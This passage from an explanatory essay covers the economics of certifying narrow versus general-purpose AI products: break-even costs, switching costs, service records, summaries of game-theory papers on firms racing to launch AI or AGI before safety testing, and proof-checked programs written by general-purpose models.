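If two suppliers split the 500,000 shipments equally, each spreads its $250,000 annual assurance cost over 250,000 shipments and needs $1.40 a shipment to break even. Both can do so while importers will pay $2.02, but only one can survive once better general-purpose models have reduced that to $1.02. The remaining narrow supplier would then have no certified rival, but would have to charge much less.

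A certificate can also lose its value if some holders don't deserve it, which brings back the market for lemons. If 40% of certified customs systems failed as often as the original general-purpose model, the importer would pay at most 82 cents for one, too little to cover the honest supplier's costs.

A certificate can stop separating good systems from ordinary ones even if every certifier is strict. This happens, for example, if the standard requires an error rate below 1% and every general-purpose model achieves 0.4%. The certifier can tighten the standard, but suppliers then have to pay for new tests.

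### What keeps customers from leaving

A company that replaces a certified component in its own product usually has to repeat some of its safety work. If that work costs a medical device maker $200,000 and the new component saves $2 a device, switching saves money only after 100,000 devices. Repeating tests protects patients when the tests would reveal real faults, but it benefits only the old supplier when the maker has to repeat them because that supplier won't let it reuse the records.

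**Service records.** Suppose the customs supplier's system makes 500 errors in a year's 500,000 shipments, and customs officers find them all. If errors are independent, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is between about 0.091% and 0.109%. Because the shipments are real, the record may also reveal rare problems that a test of 2,995 cases would miss. Such a record is useful to buyers, but a newcomer can't build one without customers. If the customs authority published every product's error rate, a good newcomer could prove itself as soon as it had handled enough shipments. A record also becomes less useful after a major update to the system.

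A supplier that doesn't change its certified product protects buyers from updates that make it worse without anyone noticing. But a general-purpose supplier could also promise to keep one version available for several years, so this advantage depends more on the contract than on the system being narrow. Not updating is also risky for the seller. If the narrow system's error rate stays at 0.1% while the general-purpose model's rate starts at 0.4% and halves every year, the two are equally reliable after two years.

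**Legal barriers.** A law that requires outside assessment of mammogram software protects patients from untested products, and patients lose nothing if a general-purpose model passes too. But if the law keeps out a rival with equally good evidence, only incumbents benefit. This can happen when the law requires a particular technology or makes newcomers wait a long time for assessment.

### Waiting while a rival sells

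All these protections help a supplier that already has customers. But a supplier that spends a year verifying its product may lose customers to a rival during that time. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this problem with two identical firms and two periods.

Each firm's product is either safe or unsafe, and neither firm knows which. A firm can launch at once, in which case everyone learns whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Or it can test privately and decide in the second period whether to launch. The test never rejects a safe product but may miss an unsafe one. The firms' risks may be correlated because AI companies use similar methods. A firm that launches a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

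Suppose the market is worth $1 million in each period to sellers of a safe product, an unsafe product creates $10 million of liability, and each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Launching without a test would lose an expected $100,000 in the first period ($900,000 minus $1 million of expected liability). Suppose also that tests are perfect, both periods count equally and the correlation between the products' risks is 0.5. The firms' combined profit would then be highest if they waited. The table shows what they do instead as the first firm's advantage grows.

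| Share of the market the first firm keeps | Gain from launching first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $42,750 | Both wait |
| 60% | $85,500 | Both wait or both launch |
| 70% | $171,000 | Both launch untested |

In the middle row, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Launching alone isn't worthwhile, because the firm bears the full $100,000 loss. If both launch, they share the market and each loses only $50,000, which is less than the gain from not arriving late. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

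Firms are more likely to race when their products are more similar. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, where an early start helps.

The opposite problem can arise when tests are imperfect. Each firm would rather the other launched first, so both wait, even though they would earn more in total if one launched early. Suppose the two products are always safe or unsafe together, the chance that they are unsafe is 13%, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps 55% of the market. If one firm launched early, both would learn whether their products were safe, and they would expect to earn $440,000 between them. But the firm that launched would expect only $48,500 of that, compared with about $151,000 if both waited. So both wait, and together they expect to earn about $301,000.

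This is "insufficient entry" from the firms' point of view, but the public may still be better off. If an unsafe product would do enormous harm and the two periods count about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither firm launches early. They recommend setting liability so that the firms' joint incentives match society's, reducing first-mover advantages, and making the products less similar. If those measures aren't enough, they think direct regulation may be justified.

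The model is discouraging for a seller who waits to verify. Choi and colleagues note that the first firm's larger share can be read as "a premium for a safe technology", because its product has proved safe in use while the latecomer's may still be risky. This premium goes to the firm that released an untested product and was lucky, rather than to the more careful firm.

However, test results in the model stay private. A public certificate that buyers trusted could show that the latecomer's product was just as safe and remove that part of the first firm's advantage. It wouldn't remove the advantage from switching costs or user data. Waiting to verify is therefore safest where customers can switch easily, but the seller will also find it harder to keep customers there.

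The main model leaves out price competition and spending on safety. It can help a seller decide when to launch, but not how much evidence to buy or what to charge for it.

### Racing for a larger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers a more extreme contest, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

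When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

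Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's expected arrival, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can make the outcome safer, but above it they make it more dangerous. The researchers therefore suggest that policies to limit the number of competitors might work best alongside support for those that remain. A cautious public project could also help.

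In a winner-take-all race, a seller that takes time to verify its product may lose everything. A supplier of customs software faces less pressure to rush, because it can still sell to importers after a rival has launched. If the rival's software assigns the wrong customs code, the supplier isn't harmed and may even gain customers.

The model's result about commitment is more useful to an ordinary seller. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and invest more in safety, they should slow down too. In the middle row of the table above, for example, a customs supplier could promise in its contracts to refund every customer if it released software before an outside test, which might give its rival a reason to wait as well. With a 70% share at stake, the promise would fail because the rival would gain by launching rather than waiting, no matter what the supplier did.

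A supplier's position in the race also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers who can move faster than safety research. Under the paper's "pacing" strategy, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The developer behind always races. A supplier with a comfortable lead can therefore wait for a certificate more easily than one trying to catch up. When the danger is low enough, though, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the developers can.

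### When a general-purpose model writes the narrow program

A buyer may not have to choose between the two kinds of product if a general-purpose model can write a narrow program and prove that the program follows the customs rules. The model would then use the program for the codes and write the letters itself.

Suppose AI work on the program and its proofs costs $5,000, the specification costs $100,000 and an outside assessor costs $150,000. Proved rules handle 99% of shipments. Other software handles the rest, and eight tests of it cost $2,900 each. The total over four years is $278,200. An importer with 200 shipments a year would pay about $348 a shipment on its own, but a trade association with 2,500 such members would pay about 14 cents a shipment.

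If the program's error rate is 0.1%, the full price to each member is $1.16, made up of 14 cents for the program, 2 cents for the general-purpose model and $1.00 in expected losses. The original narrow system had a full price of $2.50, including the letters the importer gave up. Importers would get the same assurance for much less, and the customs supplier would lose them unless it offered something similar.

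The supplier of the general-purpose model wouldn't necessarily earn the extra profit. A proof checker accepts a valid proof from any model, so the trade association can use the cheapest model that finds one. If only one model could find the proof, its supplier could charge nearly as much as the next-best method would cost, but only until a competitor's model could find it too.

The expert who writes the specification has a scarcer skill, but may find it hard to keep charging for the result. Buyers can't properly check a specification that is kept secret, but publishing it lets rivals copy it unless a licence prevents that. If the customs authority published an official version, any supplier could build on it.

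A company could also sell a promise to pay for the program's remaining errors. If expected claims were $1.00 a shipment, a price of $1.10 would leave 10 cents to cover expenses, capital and any profit. Companies with good records of past errors could price the promise most accurately, so the old customs supplier might be able to enter this business. A general-purpose supplier could enter it too, and would probably have more money to pay claims.
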